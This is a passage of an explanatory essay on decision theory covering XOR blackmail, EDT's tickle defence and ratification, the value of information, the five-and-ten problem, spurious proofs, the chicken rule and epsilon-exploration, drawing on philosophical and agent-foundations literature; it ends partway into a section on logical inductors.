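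In the smoking lesion problem, the evidence might be a craving, which is the "tickle". An agent that notices the craving already knows that it probably has the lesion. Among people with the same craving, those who smoke are no more likely to have the lesion than those who don't, so the agent may as well smoke. If T is everything the agent knows about its own beliefs and desires, then

P(S | A and T) = P(S | T)

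for every action A and every state S that the action doesn't affect. The action adds no news, and EDT then gives the same advice as CDT.

Philosophers dispute whether this works in Newcomb's problem. Lewis accepted it for fully rational agents, but thought decision theory should also advise agents who know themselves less well. The philosopher Brian Skyrms modelled deliberation as a gradual shift towards whichever action currently looks better. He found that an EDT agent could get stuck, almost sure that it would take one box, while its choice was still evidence about the money. Huttegger shows that the agent gets past this point and ends up taking both boxes if it keeps learning about its own inclinations even when the two actions look equally good. He grants that the defence can fail if the agent believes the predictor knows more about the agent's decision-making than the agent does.

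Yudkowsky and Soares write that an EDT agent pays in XOR blackmail even with perfect self-knowledge. The letter is about what the agent does, regardless of its inclinations. Even an agent that knows it is strongly inclined to pay also knows that the letter is true, so if it refused, the house would have to have termites. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) makes the same point by adding an announcement to the smoking lesion problem. An honest and all-knowing predictor tells the agent that either it has the lesion and will smoke, or it doesn't have the lesion and won't smoke. Without the announcement, an agent that knew about its craving would learn nothing more about the lesion from its choice. After the announcement, refraining means that it has no lesion, however strong the craving.

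Demski tried out the tickle defence in a comment on Fallenstein's post. An agent that knows it is the type to pay could treat the researcher's prediction as settled. It would then learn nothing about the scandal from refusing, so it would refuse, which contradicts the assumption that it is the type to pay. Demski found this implausible, because an agent that considers refusing will probably also consider that the researcher foresaw the refusal. He added that the defence fails for an agent that follows the chicken rule, because that agent can't work out in advance that it will pay.

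The tickle defence would work against a predictor who could detect only the agent's first inclination. An agent inclined to pay could take the letter as proof that it had no termites, and keep its money. But the letter would then have been false, so an honest predictor who foresaw this reasoning wouldn't have sent it.

Richard Jeffrey, who developed evidential decision theory (EDT), proposed another repair, called ratification, but it doesn't help either. Under ratification, an agent should take an action only if it still looks best assuming the agent has decided on it. An agent that has decided to pay still thinks that refusing would mean termites. An agent that has decided to refuse, but thinks there is some chance it will pay anyway, still finds that paying would be better news. It avoids this conclusion only if it gives paying a probability of exactly zero, because EDT then has no value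 to assign to paying. Yudkowsky and Soares, following the philosopher James Joyce, object that a theory of rational choice shouldn't need someone else to first find the best action and convince the agent that it will take that action.

### How good does the predictor have to be?

An evidentialist might reply that no real agent could be so sure of a stranger's letter. Suppose the predictor knows whether there are termites but predicts the agent's response correctly only with probability q. If c is the chance of termites before the letter, then

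P(termites | letter, refuse) = cq / (cq + (1 − c)(1 − q))

P(termites | letter, pay) = c(1 − q) / (c(1 − q) + (1 − c)q)

With a 1% chance of termites, an EDT agent that has received the letter expects these losses:

| Predictor's accuracy | Expected loss if it refuses | Expected loss if it pays |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | $500,000 | $1,102 |
| 90% | $83,333 | $2,121 |
| 60% | $14,925 | $7,689 |
| 51% | $10,404 | $10,612 |

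The agent pays any predictor who is right more than about 51.3% of the time. The $1,000 demand is so small compared with the cost of termites that the agent will pay it for even slightly better news. In Fallenstein's version, the demand is two thirds of the possible loss, and the researcher has to be right about 99.8% of the time for the agent to pay. At 99% accuracy, refusing would mean only a 28% chance of a scandal, and the agent would keep its $100 million. Doubt about the predictor's accuracy therefore protects an EDT agent from very large demands but not from modest ones. Doubt about her honesty has a similar effect, because it weakens the correlation without removing it.

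If everyone who receives a letter from a perfect predictor pays, no letter ever reaches a house with termites, so an agent could never learn from experience alone that refusing to pay is correlated with having termites. It would have to rely on the predictor's reputation or on knowing how she works.

Isaacs and Levinstein describe a case that needs no such trust, because the only predictions in it are the agent's own. Captors toss a fair coin to decide whether to free their prisoner, John, or torture him. They show him a light on two occasions. Each light has a 90% chance of being red if he will be tortured, and a 90% chance of being green if he will be freed. Whenever John sees red, he may pay $1 to make any later light red too. The captors then erase his memory, so he never knows which occasion it is, but he is certain that he would decide the same way both times.

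If John doesn't pay, a red light means a 90% chance of torture. If he does, the light may be red only because he paid last time, so it is weaker evidence of torture. In a version of the case that avoids a dispute about how to reason from repeated experiences, the chance given a red light is 86.7% if he pays. Under EDT, John should therefore pay, even though the captors torture payers exactly as often as non-payers and the only difference is that payers see more red lights. Isaacs and Levinstein accept that XOR blackmail supports Lewis's charge, but think their own case supports it more strongly. They concede that ratification would plausibly change EDT's verdict on John, though they are sceptical of it for other reasons.

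### With the letter in hand

Evidentialists can also accept the calculation and say that paying is right. Among agents who have received a letter from a perfect predictor, those who paid lost $1,000 and those who refused lost $1,000,000. The argument resembles the one for taking one box in Newcomb's problem.

But this comparison leaves out the payers who had termites and never received a letter. With 10,000 houses, payers lose $109.9 million in total and refusers lose $100 million. In Newcomb's problem, the people who take one box do better when we count everyone who plays, and their opponents have to restrict the comparison. In XOR blackmail, the evidentialist has to restrict it, and the restriction is less fair because the agents' own policies determine whether the letter-holders are the ones with termites.

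An evidentialist may answer that an agent with a letter is choosing for its own house, not for 10,000 houses, and shouldn't ignore what it has learned about that house. This position is consistent, but the agent's own earlier preferences count against it. Before any letter came, the same EDT agent would have paid up to $990 to bind itself to refuse. Demski notes that an agent that knew of the researcher's plan would send the e-mails to its spam folder.

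Treutlein (2017), in *Anthropic uncertainty in the Evidential Blackmail*, suggests how an EDT agent could take a more impartial view even after reading the letter. If the predictor works by simulating the agent, an agent reading the letter can't tell whether it is the real agent or the simulated one. The predictor has to show the simulated agent the letter whether or not there are termites, so reading it is weaker evidence than it seemed.

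Whether the agent then refuses depends on how it reasons about which copy it is. It might reason that some copy of it was bound to read the letter, whether or not the house had termites. The chance of termites would then stay at 1%, and paying would only add to its expected loss. Or it might count every reading of the letter equally. Suppose the predictor runs one simulation for each of 10,000 houses. If all the owners would pay, there are 10,000 simulated readings and 9,900 real ones, and 100 of these 19,900 readings, or about 0.5%, concern houses with termites. If all the owners would refuse, the figure is 200 out of 10,100, or about 2%. Paying therefore still lowers the agent's estimate of the chance of termites by about 1.5 percentage points. That is worth almost $15,000 to the agent, so it pays the $1,000. A predictor who knows that the agent follows EDT may not need a simulation to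 foresee that it will pay.

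## Would the agent do better to refuse the information?

An agent that pays up in XOR blackmail would have kept its money if it had never seen the letter. This goes against the usual advice to find out what you can before you decide. In 1967, the statistician I. J. Good proved that an agent that gets free information before choosing can expect to do at least as well as one that chooses without it. Skyrms reports in *The Value of Knowledge* that Frank Ramsey had sketched a version of the theorem in the 1920s.

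Ahmed and Salow illustrate the theorem in *Don't Look Now* with a $1 bet on a racehorse. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the horse has a 40% chance of winning. A bet would lose 20 cents on average, so the gambler doesn't bet. A tipster then offers her a free forecast. Half the time he forecasts a win, and the horse then has a 70% chance of winning. Otherwise it has a 10% chance. If she bets only when he forecasts a win, she gains 40 cents on average each time she bets, so listening to him is worth 20 cents on average. If his forecasts were worthless, she could ignore them and be no worse off.

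For the proof, let P(m) be the probability of hearing message m, and EU(a | m) the expected utility of action a after hearing it. An agent that chooses now gets

max over a of Σ P(m) EU(a | m),

where the sum runs over all the messages. An agent that listens first gets

Σ P(m) × (max over a of EU(a | m)).

The second amount can't be smaller, because an agent that can choose a different action for each message can also choose the same one every time. Ahmed and Salow compare this to a government that wants the highest total income and lets each state have the tax regime that suits it best. Every state does at least as well as it would under a single national regime, so the country does too.

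Skyrms spells out what the proof assumes. Getting the information must not spoil what the agent wants to use, as happens in an Abbott and Costello film when Costello lights a match to make sure it is dry. The agent must also be certain that it will respond sensibly to what it learns. Both formulas use the same P(m), so the chance of each message can't depend on whether the agent listens or on what it then does. The tipster's forecasts satisfy this condition, but predictions about the agent's own choice, or about how that choice will turn out, may not.

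### Paying to keep the box closed

Suppose the agent in Newcomb's problem may look inside box B before choosing, and the predictor has taken this into account. Skyrms uses such a case to show that Good's theorem fails for EDT. An EDT agent that looked would take both boxes whatever it saw, and the predictor would have foreseen that. With a 99% accurate predictor and the usual prizes, the agent expects $11,000 if it looks and $990,000 if it doesn't. It would therefore pay up to $979,000 to keep the box closed. In Isaacs and Levinstein's version, the experimenters charge only $1 for this.

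Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* shows where the proof goes wrong. An agent that expects to take only box B, without looking inside, is 99% sure that the box is full. If the agent uses that probability in Good's formula, looking seems to be worth 0.99 × $1,001,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $991,000, or $1,000 more than not looking. But the box is 99% likely to be full if the agent doesn't look and only 1% likely if it does.

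CDT agents sometimes prefer ignorance too. In another of Schwarz's cases, an agent must take either a black box or a white one, and may first look out of the window to see whether it is raining, which has no bearing on the money. A reliable predictor put $1 in the black box if she predicted that the agent would look, and $2 in the white box if she predicted that it wouldn't. The agent thinks the two predictions equally likely. If it doesn't look, it will take the white box, which is worth $1 on average. If it looks, it will become confident that she predicted this and take the black box, which by its present estimate is worth only 50 cents. So it doesn't look.

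An FDT agent wouldn't look out of the window either, because it would expect $2 for not looking and $1 for looking. This seems to conflict with Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that FDT agents never give free information a negative value. The claim can still stand if "free" also rules out cases where a predictor pays people not to look.

### Mary and the baseball games

In *No Regrets*, Arntzenius (2007) describes an EDT agent, Mary, who bets on a long series of baseball games between the Yankees and the Red Sox. She knows that the Yankees win 90% of them, and she must choose one of two bets on each game.

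| | Yankees win | Red Sox win |
|---|---|---|
| Mary bets on the Yankees | gains $1 | loses $2 |
| Mary bets on the Red Sox | loses $1 | gains $2 |

Without a prediction, Mary would bet on the Yankees and gain an average of 0.9 × $1 − 0.1 × $2 = $0.70 a game. But before each bet, a perfect predictor of both her choices and the games tells her whether she will win her bet. If he says she will win, she reasons that betting on the Yankees will bring her $1 and betting on the Red Sox $2. If he says she will lose, she reasons that the Yankees bet will cost her $2 and the Red Sox bet $1. So she bets on the Red Sox whatever he says, and loses an average of 0.9 × $1 − 0.1 × $2 = $0.70 a game.

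The predictor never lies to Mary. Because she always bets on the Red Sox, he tells her before 90% of the games that she will lose. If she always bet on the Yankees, he would tell her just as often that she will win. A consistent message has to be true only of the bet she makes on hearing it, but Mary treats the message as if it would be true whichever bet she made. When he says she will lose, the Yankees are about to win, and a bet on them would have paid.

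He can make an announcement before every game only because Mary bets the same way whatever he says. Suppose she instead bet on the Yankees when he said she would win and on the Red Sox when he said she would lose. Before a game that the Red Sox were going to win, both announcements would be false, so he would have to keep quiet.

### Does the case count against EDT?

Arntzenius devised the baseball case to answer a taunt that evidentialists direct at people who take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" In this case, the EDT agents end up poorer, and everyone can foresee that they will.

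Ahmed and Price (2011), in *Arntzenius on “Why ain’cha rich?”*, object that the example is subtly incoherent. They draw on the philosopher Michael Dummett, who thought that nobody could sensibly believe she can affect a past event if she could find out whether it had happened whatever she intended to do. Mary's reasoning raises a similar difficulty, because she treats the winner of the game as depending on her bet when she already knows how the bet will turn out.

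Ahmed and Price also object that Arntzenius averages over the wrong set of bets. *Why ain'cha rich?*, by Schwarz, discusses a related answer from a later book by Ahmed, who would judge a bet by what Mary can foresee from the information she has when she makes it. Among bettors told they will win, Red Sox backers get $2 and Yankees backers get $1. Among bettors told they will lose, Red Sox backers lose $1 and Yankees backers lose $2. Red Sox backers do better by $1 in both groups, but Yankees backers do better overall because 90% of their bets are in the winning group, compared with 10% of Red Sox bets.

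Schwarz replies that judging bets in this way is just what EDT recommends, so the argument assumes its own conclusion. He prefers to compare people who face the same facts outside their control, but admits he has no neutral defence of that choice either. He thinks arguments about who ends up rich always beg the question.

Whichever comparison is right, Mary shouldn't want to hear the announcement. Before the predictor speaks, she can expect, by EDT's own calculation, to gain 70 cents if she doesn't hear him and lose 70 cents if she does, so she would pay up to $1.40 a game to avoid hearing him.

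A CDT agent would bet on the Yankees even after the announcement if, as Arntzenius assumes, it has no opinion about which bet it will make. But if it is sure it will bet on the Yankees and hears that it will lose, it will conclude that the Red Sox are going to win and want to switch. Once it is sure it will bet on the Red Sox, it will conclude from the same announcement that the Yankees are going to win and want to switch back. David Lewis thought that choices made with this kind of foreknowledge were much harder for decision theory than Newcomb's problem. *Decision and foreknowledge* argues that they pose no new threat to CDT.

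### The price of ignorance

Arntzenius objects that an EDT agent can foresee that new information will change its mind, and in which direction. If a friend with your beliefs and goals learned something more and could tell you what to do but not what she had learned, you would take her advice. Your better-informed future self is like that friend, so if you already know what she will advise, you should follow her advice now. Mary can't do this, because she prefers the Yankees before the announcement even though she knows she will prefer the Red Sox after it, whatever she hears.

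The EDT investor in Fallenstein's story is in the same position. Demski expected the investor, if forewarned, to set up a spam filter, which would be worth up to $99.6 million to it. The filter would only protect the investor from its own reaction to a true statement, and would do nothing to prevent a scandal.

CDT agents can also want to restrain themselves in this way. In Newcomb's problem, a CDT agent that the predictor hadn't yet examined would pay for a potion that made it too weak to lift two boxes.

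If an agent will pay to avoid information, other people can charge it for withholding that information. Mary's predictor could charge her $1.39 before each game to say nothing. She would accept, since she would then lose 69 cents a game instead of 70, and he would collect his fee without making any predictions. Ahmed and Salow discuss a bookie who charges $1 to withhold information from people whose attitude to risk violates one of Good's assumptions. Some philosophers reply that there are no such bookies, and that anyone who knew of one would avoid him.

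### Paying for news that changes nothing

Isaacs and Levinstein are fairly lenient towards the agent that pays $1 to keep box B closed. It expects its later self to make what it now considers the wrong choice, and it cannot bind that later self, so a small fee is worth paying. They think John, the prisoner who pays $1 to make any later light red, has no such excuse, because none of his later decisions depends on what he learns from the lights.

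Suppose 200 prisoners are in John's position and 100 of them will be tortured. If none of them pays, they see 200 red lights in total, 180 of them before torture. If they all pay, they see 218 red lights, 189 of them before torture. Paying makes each red light less alarming, because the share that come before torture falls from 90% to 86.7%, but the captors still torture 100 people.

Isaacs and Levinstein compare this to a company that predicts migraines and warns its customers a day ahead. For an extra fee, it will also send false warnings at random, which makes each warning less worrying without preventing any headaches. Even an EDT agent wouldn't buy this service for the future, but it would be pleased to learn that it had bought the service in the past, because today's warning might then be false. John pays for the same reason, because paying now is evidence that he paid last time.

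A dispute about memory complicates the case. On one view, which Isaacs and Levinstein call the Relevance Limiting Thesis, John learns from a red light only that he sees red at least once. He is equally likely to see red at least once whether or not he pays, and given that he does, the chance of torture is about 84% either way, so EDT gives him no reason to pay. Isaacs and Levinstein think most philosophers reject this view, but they also change the case so that the dispute doesn't matter. A second coin decides whether the first light is bright and the second dim, or the other way round. John then never has the same experience twice, and all the major views give the figures of 90% and 86.7%.

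Ahmed has defended EDT by distinguishing several senses of "playing the ostrich". He applies the charge only to a theory that would have people change their beliefs directly, for instance by taking a pill that makes everything seem fine. EDT doesn't recommend the pill. Isaacs and Levinstein agree, and say they don't want to argue over the definition. They object that John spends money and gets only better news for it.

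### What refusing costs

An agent has to refuse a message before it knows the contents, and throwing the letter away unopened may not be enough. In XOR blackmail, an owner who never opens letters never pays, so the predictor writes to him only if he has termites. If he knows her rule, he learns as much from seeing the envelope as he would from reading the letter. An EDT agent that saw the envelope would be tempted to open it and pay, for the same reason as before. To be safe, the agent must not learn that a letter has arrived.

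Not getting a letter can be just as informative as getting one. An owner who would pay receives a letter if and only if his house has no termites. If he knows that any letter would come by Friday, and none does, he knows that the house has termites.

That knowledge can be valuable. Suppose that an owner who learns of termites early saves $200,000 of the $1,000,000 damage. With a 1% chance of termites, the expected losses are:

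- An owner who would read the letter and refuse: $8,000
- An owner who would read the letter and pay: $8,990
- An owner who never finds out whether a letter came: $10,000

Now the owner who would pay does better than the one who avoids the letters, because he can treat the house as soon as Friday passes without a letter. Avoiding the letters is the best protection for an EDT agent only if early warning would save it less than $99,000.

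Mary's earplugs have a similar drawback, because they also block messages that would help her. If a predictor told her which team was going to win, instead of whether she would win her bet, her average gain would rise from 70 cents a game to $1.10. Good's theorem applies to that message because the result of the game doesn't depend on her bet. She could have a secretary listen for her and pass on only the useful messages, as long as she couldn't work out the others from the secretary's silence.

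## Why is it not enough to keep the agent from knowing its own choice?

Earplugs would protect Mary only from what other people tell her. An agent that can reason about itself may work out its own choice without being told, and this alone can make it fail at very easy decisions. Researchers therefore suspected that self-knowledge was the problem and tried several ways to limit it.

### The five-and-ten problem

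An agent that cares only about money can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill. It should obviously take the $10. Demski and Garrabrant use this case to show what can go wrong when an agent thinks about itself as just another part of the world.

Suppose the agent follows EDT and is certain that it will take the $5. To work out what taking the $10 would lead to, it has to divide by its probability of taking the $10, which is zero, so it can't conclude that the $10 is better. This problem is hard to avoid in standard probability theory, which gives every logical truth a probability of 1. If an agent knows its own program, and that program leads to the $5, the agent should be certain that it will take the $5. Real agents can't work out everything that follows from what they know, but they might still work out which option they will take.

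An agent that relies on proofs can do worse, because it may get a definite answer that is wrong. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that knows its own program and the rules of the game. It searches at length for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the $5, I get x, and if I take the $10, I get y", where x is more than y. It takes the $5 if it finds such a proof and the $10 otherwise.

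This seems safe, because the $10 bill really is worth more. But let P be the statement "if the agent takes the $5, it gets $5, and if the agent takes the $10, it gets $0". In formal logic, an "if … then" statement is false only when the first part is true and the second part is false. "If the agent takes the $10, it gets $0" is therefore true of any agent that doesn't take the $10. The argument then runs as follows:

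1. Suppose P has a proof.
2. The agent will find it, given enough time, and take the $5.
3. It then gets $5, so the first half of P is true.
4. It doesn't take the $10, so the second half of P is true as well.
5. Therefore, if P has a proof, P is true.

The agent can go through this argument itself, because every step follows from its program and the rules of the game. In 1955, the logician Martin Löb proved that if a formal system can prove "if P has a proof, P is true", then it can prove P. So P does have a proof, and the agent finds it and takes the $5.

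Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. More generally, a spurious counterfactual is a claim that makes an action look bad only because the agent isn't going to take it. Thinking for longer doesn't help, because the proof contains no mistake. Experience doesn't help either, because the agent never takes the $10 and so never sees what would happen.

### Choosing which proof the agent sees

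Whether the agent fails depends on how it searches for proofs. If it tries short proofs first and acts on the first one it finds about the payoffs, it takes the $10, because the correct payoffs in this game are very easy to prove. In a game where they are harder to prove, the shortest proof may be a spurious one.

Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, worked out exactly when a simple kind of agent fails. The agent can tell, for any statement, whether a proof of it exists. For each action, it tries the possible payoffs in a fixed order and stops at the first one it can prove. It takes the $5 bill if it tries $0 first for the $10 bill and $5 first for the $5 bill, but it takes the $10 bill if it tries $10 first for that bill. The order matters because an agent that could prove it wouldn't take the $10 could prove any payoff for that bill, and would record whichever it tried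 first.

Someone who controls the order can therefore control the agent. The programmer Vladimir Slepnev constructed such a case in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*. His agent checks a proof it receives from another program. If the proof validly shows that some action is best, the agent takes that action. Otherwise it works out what to do by itself. The other program ignores the natural proofs and passes on a spurious one. Like Ruth's forecast, the proof is correct because the agent acts on it. A reader commenting on the example remarked that a source like this "can argue you into doing anything at all".

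### Can a deliberating agent predict itself?

Philosophers had their own reasons for keeping self-prediction out of decisions. Spohn (2012), in *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, restates a principle he first defended in 1977, that a model of someone's decision should not assign probabilities to the acts she is choosing between. She forms an intention from her beliefs and desires, and that intention may then lead her to believe that she will carry it out. Since this belief plays no part in forming the intention, the model can leave it out.

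If the agent didn't assign any probability to taking the $10, it wouldn't be dividing by a probability of zero. It could still have a view about what taking the $10 would lead to. Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, note that Ramsey thought a person could believe q to some degree given p without having any definite degree of belief in p.

Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, reaches a similar conclusion by considering bets. Suppose an agent that prefers the $10 bill can buy a ticket that pays $1 if it takes that bill. It should be willing to pay up to $1, because it can take the bill and collect. If the most it would pay measures its probability of taking the $10, it is certain that it will. But Levi thinks a deliberating agent must regard every option as a serious possibility, so if it were certain, taking the $5 would no longer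 be an option and it would have nothing to decide. He concludes that an agent shouldn't use probabilities for its current options to calculate expected values. He thinks such probabilities are useless for deliberation, though not incoherent.

James Joyce replies that the betting argument shows only that these probabilities are hard to measure. As Liu and Price explain, he thinks a person's beliefs about her own decisions are self-fulfilling. If she becomes more confident that she will decide to do something, her confidence is evidence that she will. So her confidence can rise as an option comes to look better, and once she is certain, she has decided. Joyce agrees with Levi that "I will probably do this, so I should" is always bad reasoning. Liu and Price think Joyce and Levi disagree mainly about what to call a belief.

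Alan Hájek, who also rejects the principle in *Deliberation welcomes prediction* (2016), points out that one gap in an agent's beliefs would create others. He imagines choosing between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, knowing that his wife will be worried if and only if he goes to Iraq. If he can't have a probability for going to Iraq, he can't have one for her being worried either. He also finds it odd that onlookers could have a probability for his choice when he couldn't, since he usually has better evidence about his own mind. Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, answer that such gaps are ordinary. An airport arrivals board shows no time for a flight while its flaps are turning, even though it is about to show the latest one.

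To remain ignorant of its choice, an agent must also remain ignorant of every fact from which it could infer that choice. In Hájek's holiday example, he could have inferred where he was going if someone had told him that his wife was going to be worried. Spohn's and Levi's arguments also don't limit what other people can know. Liu and Price imagine a man who carries a digital assistant that keeps up-to-date probabilities for his actions. Even if he has no such probabilities while he deliberates, the assistant does, and it could tell him one of them.

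Hieronymi (2026), in *Prediction and Decision*, doubts that knowing one's own choice has to interfere with making it. Suppose a woman is wondering whether to adopt a child. A friend who knows her well is sure that she will, and she trusts the friend's judgement. She can be confident that she will adopt and still weigh the reasons, because whether she adopts depends on her decision.

People also seem to handle the five-and-ten problem. Demski and Garrabrant suggest that someone who knows she will take the $10 might imagine that she would have to be blind to take the $5. This assumption is strange but harmless, because she still takes the $10. The formal agent makes an equally strange assumption about what would happen if it took the $10, and so it takes the $5. If they are right, the underlying fault is in how the agent evaluates actions it isn't going to take, and keeping it ignorant of its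 choice only works around that fault.

### A little uncertainty

A real machine can't be completely sure that its hardware will work, so it might always leave some chance that it will do something unexpected, which would avoid dividing by zero. But Demski and Garrabrant point out that an agent that is 95% sure it is in a five-and-ten problem can still make the usual mistake within that 95%.

Uncertainty can also mislead the agent about its alternatives. For example, suppose an agent is confident that it almost always takes the left path. It might go right if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits, but then it would be insane, which would have many other bad consequences.

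Suppose the left path is worth 5 to a working robot and the right path is worth 10, but a damaged robot that goes right falls into a ditch, which is worth −100. The robot believes it would go right only if a cosmic ray had hit it and damaged it, so it expects −100 from going right. The chance of a cosmic ray doesn't matter, whether it is one in a thousand or one in a trillion, because conditioning on going right removes every case in which the ray missed. The robot therefore always goes left, and its belief that only a damaged robot would go right stays true.

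The robot has an accurate view of when it goes right, but it needs to know what would happen if it went right while working normally. It could find out by occasionally going right, as it would under epsilon-exploration.

### The chicken rule

Vladimir Nesov proposed a different remedy, which Slepnev described in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011). The agent first checks whether it can prove that it will not take some action. If it can, it takes that action immediately. Slepnev called this playing chicken with the universe, and it became known as the chicken rule. An agent that proves it will take one action has also proved that it won't take the others, so the rule makes it take one of the others instead.

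In the five-and-ten problem, suppose an agent with the chicken rule could prove that it would get $0 if it took the $10. From the rules of the game, it can also prove that it would get $10 if it took the $10. It can't get both amounts, so it could prove that it won't take the $10. The rule would then make it take the $10, and it would have proved something false. This can't happen if the agent's formal system proves only truths, so the agent finds only the correct payoff for each bill and takes the $10.

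As long as the agent's formal system is sound, the agent never finds a proof to defy, so it never has to carry out its threat. Each action remains possible as far as the agent can tell, so it can ask what each one would lead to and get a sensible answer.

For the agents he studied, Benson-Tilsen proved that something like the chicken rule is the only way to guarantee the best result. If the agent knows only which actions and payoffs are possible, it must try the highest possible payoff first for every action. If it could then prove that it wouldn't take some action, that action would appear to give the highest payoff, and the agent would take it. Benson-Tilsen finds the rule unsatisfying because the agent seems to be "deliberately sabotaging its own self-knowledge". He also notes that the rule is hard to adapt to agents that use probabilities. For those agents, *Two Major Obstacles for Logical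 Inductor Decision Theory* treats epsilon-exploration as the equivalent fix.

The possibilities that the rule keeps open can be strange. The forum post *Musings on Exploration* discusses a troll who will blow up a bridge as the agent crosses it if the ordinary rules of arithmetic contain a contradiction. Crossing safely is worth 1, staying put 0.5, and crossing as the bridge explodes 0. An agent that follows the chicken rule and uses those rules of arithmetic in its proofs can prove that if it crosses, the bridge will explode. It therefore stays put, although the bridge would have held. Like the robot that imagines going right only with damaged circuits, it judges an action by a case in which something has already gone wrong. The post describes the troll as an unfair test because the troll targets the mechanism the agent uses to consider its options.

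In the comments on *Decision Theory*, Garrabrant mentions another weakness of the chicken rule. The rule was meant for an agent that has already drawn every conclusion that follows from what it has proved. A program that produces proofs haphazardly might prove "I take the $5 and 1 + 1 = 2" without proving "I take the $5". The rule wouldn't apply, but the statement it did prove would be enough to complete a spurious proof.

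### What the predictor can still tell the agent

The chicken rule prevents the agent from proving what it will do, but a predictor can still know what it will do. For example, Slepnev's readers can tell that his agent will take one box in Newcomb's problem because they assume that its formal system proves only true statements. The system can't prove this about itself.

Suppose the agent in XOR blackmail trusts the predictor completely and follows EDT, except when the chicken rule applies. If the predictor told the agent what it was going to do, it would do the opposite. The predictor can instead send a message that links the agent's action to something else the agent doesn't know.

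| Message | What the agent can prove | What the agent does | When the message is consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You will pay" | That it will pay | Refuses | Never |
| "You will refuse" | That it will refuse | Pays | Never |
| "Either you have termites or you will pay, but not both" | Neither | Pays | When there are no termites |

The third message doesn't trigger the rule, because the agent doesn't know whether it has termites. The agent therefore compares the two actions as any EDT agent would, and pays.

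This is why Demski thought the tickle defence would fail for such an agent in Fallenstein's story about the stock market. The rule that saves the agent in the five-and-ten problem also keeps it from knowing that it will pay, because it can't rule out having to defy a proof. It does know that the researcher has predicted it correctly, so refusing still looks like evidence of a scandal, and it pays the $100 million.

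Complete self-knowledge wouldn't help an EDT agent here either. If it were certain that it would pay, it would give refusing zero probability, so any probability conditional on refusing would be 0/0, which is undefined. The tickle defence works only if the agent knows its own inclination but still gives some probability to acting against it.

The predictor also has to withhold other facts that would let the agent deduce its choice. If the agent learned that its house had no termites, it could combine this with the letter and prove that it was going to pay. It would then refuse, making the letter false, so the predictor can send the letter only if she doesn't tell the agent whether it has termites.

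A similar message can remove the robot's uncertainty about its hardware. Suppose a predictor truthfully tells the robot that no cosmic ray has hit it. The robot believes it goes right only when damaged, so it becomes certain that it will go left. The division by zero then returns, even though the predictor told the robot only about its circuits.

### The twin and the consistency checker

A reader of *Decision Theory* suggested giving the agent a chance ε of doing otherwise, where ε is smaller than any positive number. If the agent proved that the $5 bill was worth $5 and the $10 bill was worth $0, it would take the $5 with probability 1 − ε and the $10 with probability ε, and so would expect 5 − 5ε dollars. But the $10 bill is worth $10, so its actual expected payoff would be 5 + 5ε dollars. The proof would no longer make itself true, and the argument from Löb's theorem would fail.

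Garrabrant replied with a case in which the agent has a twin that runs the same program and faces its own five-and-ten problem. A consistency checker compares their choices, and neither agent gets anything if the choices differ. Let p be the probability that the agent takes the $10.

The agent can prove that its twin will do whatever it does, which makes its expected payoff 5 + 5p dollars. But by Löb's theorem, it can also prove that its twin will take the $5. In that case, it would get nothing for taking the $10, so its expected payoff would be 5 − 5p dollars. By the first formula it should take the $10, and by the second it should take the $5. The reader hadn't specified what the agent should do if it proved two different formulas, so Garrabrant assumed that it would fall back on the $5. The twin does the same, which makes the agent's conclusion about the twin true, and each gets $5 when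 they could have had $10.

The agent disregards any proof about its own choice, because there is always a chance that it will do something else. It has no such reason to disregard a proof about its twin, from which it can learn just as much about itself. Garrabrant argues that the suggested fix relies on someone having drawn a boundary between the agent and its environment in advance. If a copy of the agent is outside that boundary, the agent can still learn about its own choice from facts about its environment.

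The reader answered that the agent and its twin would each have a separate tiny chance of doing otherwise, so the agent couldn't prove that they would match. The expected payoff from taking the $10 would then be almost exactly $10. This works as long as the agent believes in those chances. But in the reader's design, the component that supposedly provides the chance is permanently set to the same value, so a predictor who had examined both machines could truthfully tell the agent that they would match.

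Garrabrant considers two fixes. An agent that finds conflicting proofs could take an action that exposes the conflict, which is very close to the chicken rule. The agent could instead use a formal system that cannot prove what the agent will do, but he thinks the chicken rule is the natural starting point for building one.

### Would an agent keep the chicken rule?

An agent that could rewrite its own program might delete the rule. Benson-Tilsen left open whether it would. *Musings on Exploration* predicts that agents would remove steps that force them to explore, because exploring can be disastrous. A commenter on the post disagrees, at least about the chicken rule. The agent never actually has to defy a proof, although it can't know this, and it can see that without the rule it would be unable to reason about the alternatives.

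The same comment compares the decision to use the chicken rule to the transparent Newcomb problem, where an agent that would leave the $1,000 behind on seeing the million usually gets to see the million. Similarly, an agent that would defy a proof of its own choice gets to deliberate without one. Both policies look foolish in the situations they apply to. An agent that had just proved it would take the $10 would have to take the $5 instead. But because it would do that, it never finds the proof, so it can take the $10. Its protection from self-knowledge therefore depends on its response policy, which is also what a predictor uses to steer it.

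## What does random exploration teach an agent that others can predict?

The chicken rule suits an agent that decides by searching for proofs. Many agents have to learn from experience what their actions lead to, and they can't learn much about an action they never take. Under epsilon-exploration, the agent takes each action with some small probability, ε, even if it expects the action to turn out badly. This solves the five-and-ten problem. But if others can predict the agent and respond to what they expect it to do, the agent can draw the wrong conclusions from exploring.

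### How a wrong belief survives

Garrabrant's *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes a learning agent that keeps taking the $5 bill. The agent relies on a logical inductor, an algorithm introduced in *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016). The algorithm assigns a probability to every statement in a formal language and improves its probabilities over time. The statements can be about number theory, the results of very long computations, or the algorithm's own probabilities. The algorithm works like a betting market in which programs called traders buy and sell bets on each statement. The price of a bet that pays $1 if the statement is true serves as the statement's probability. Traders that bet badly lose money and influence.

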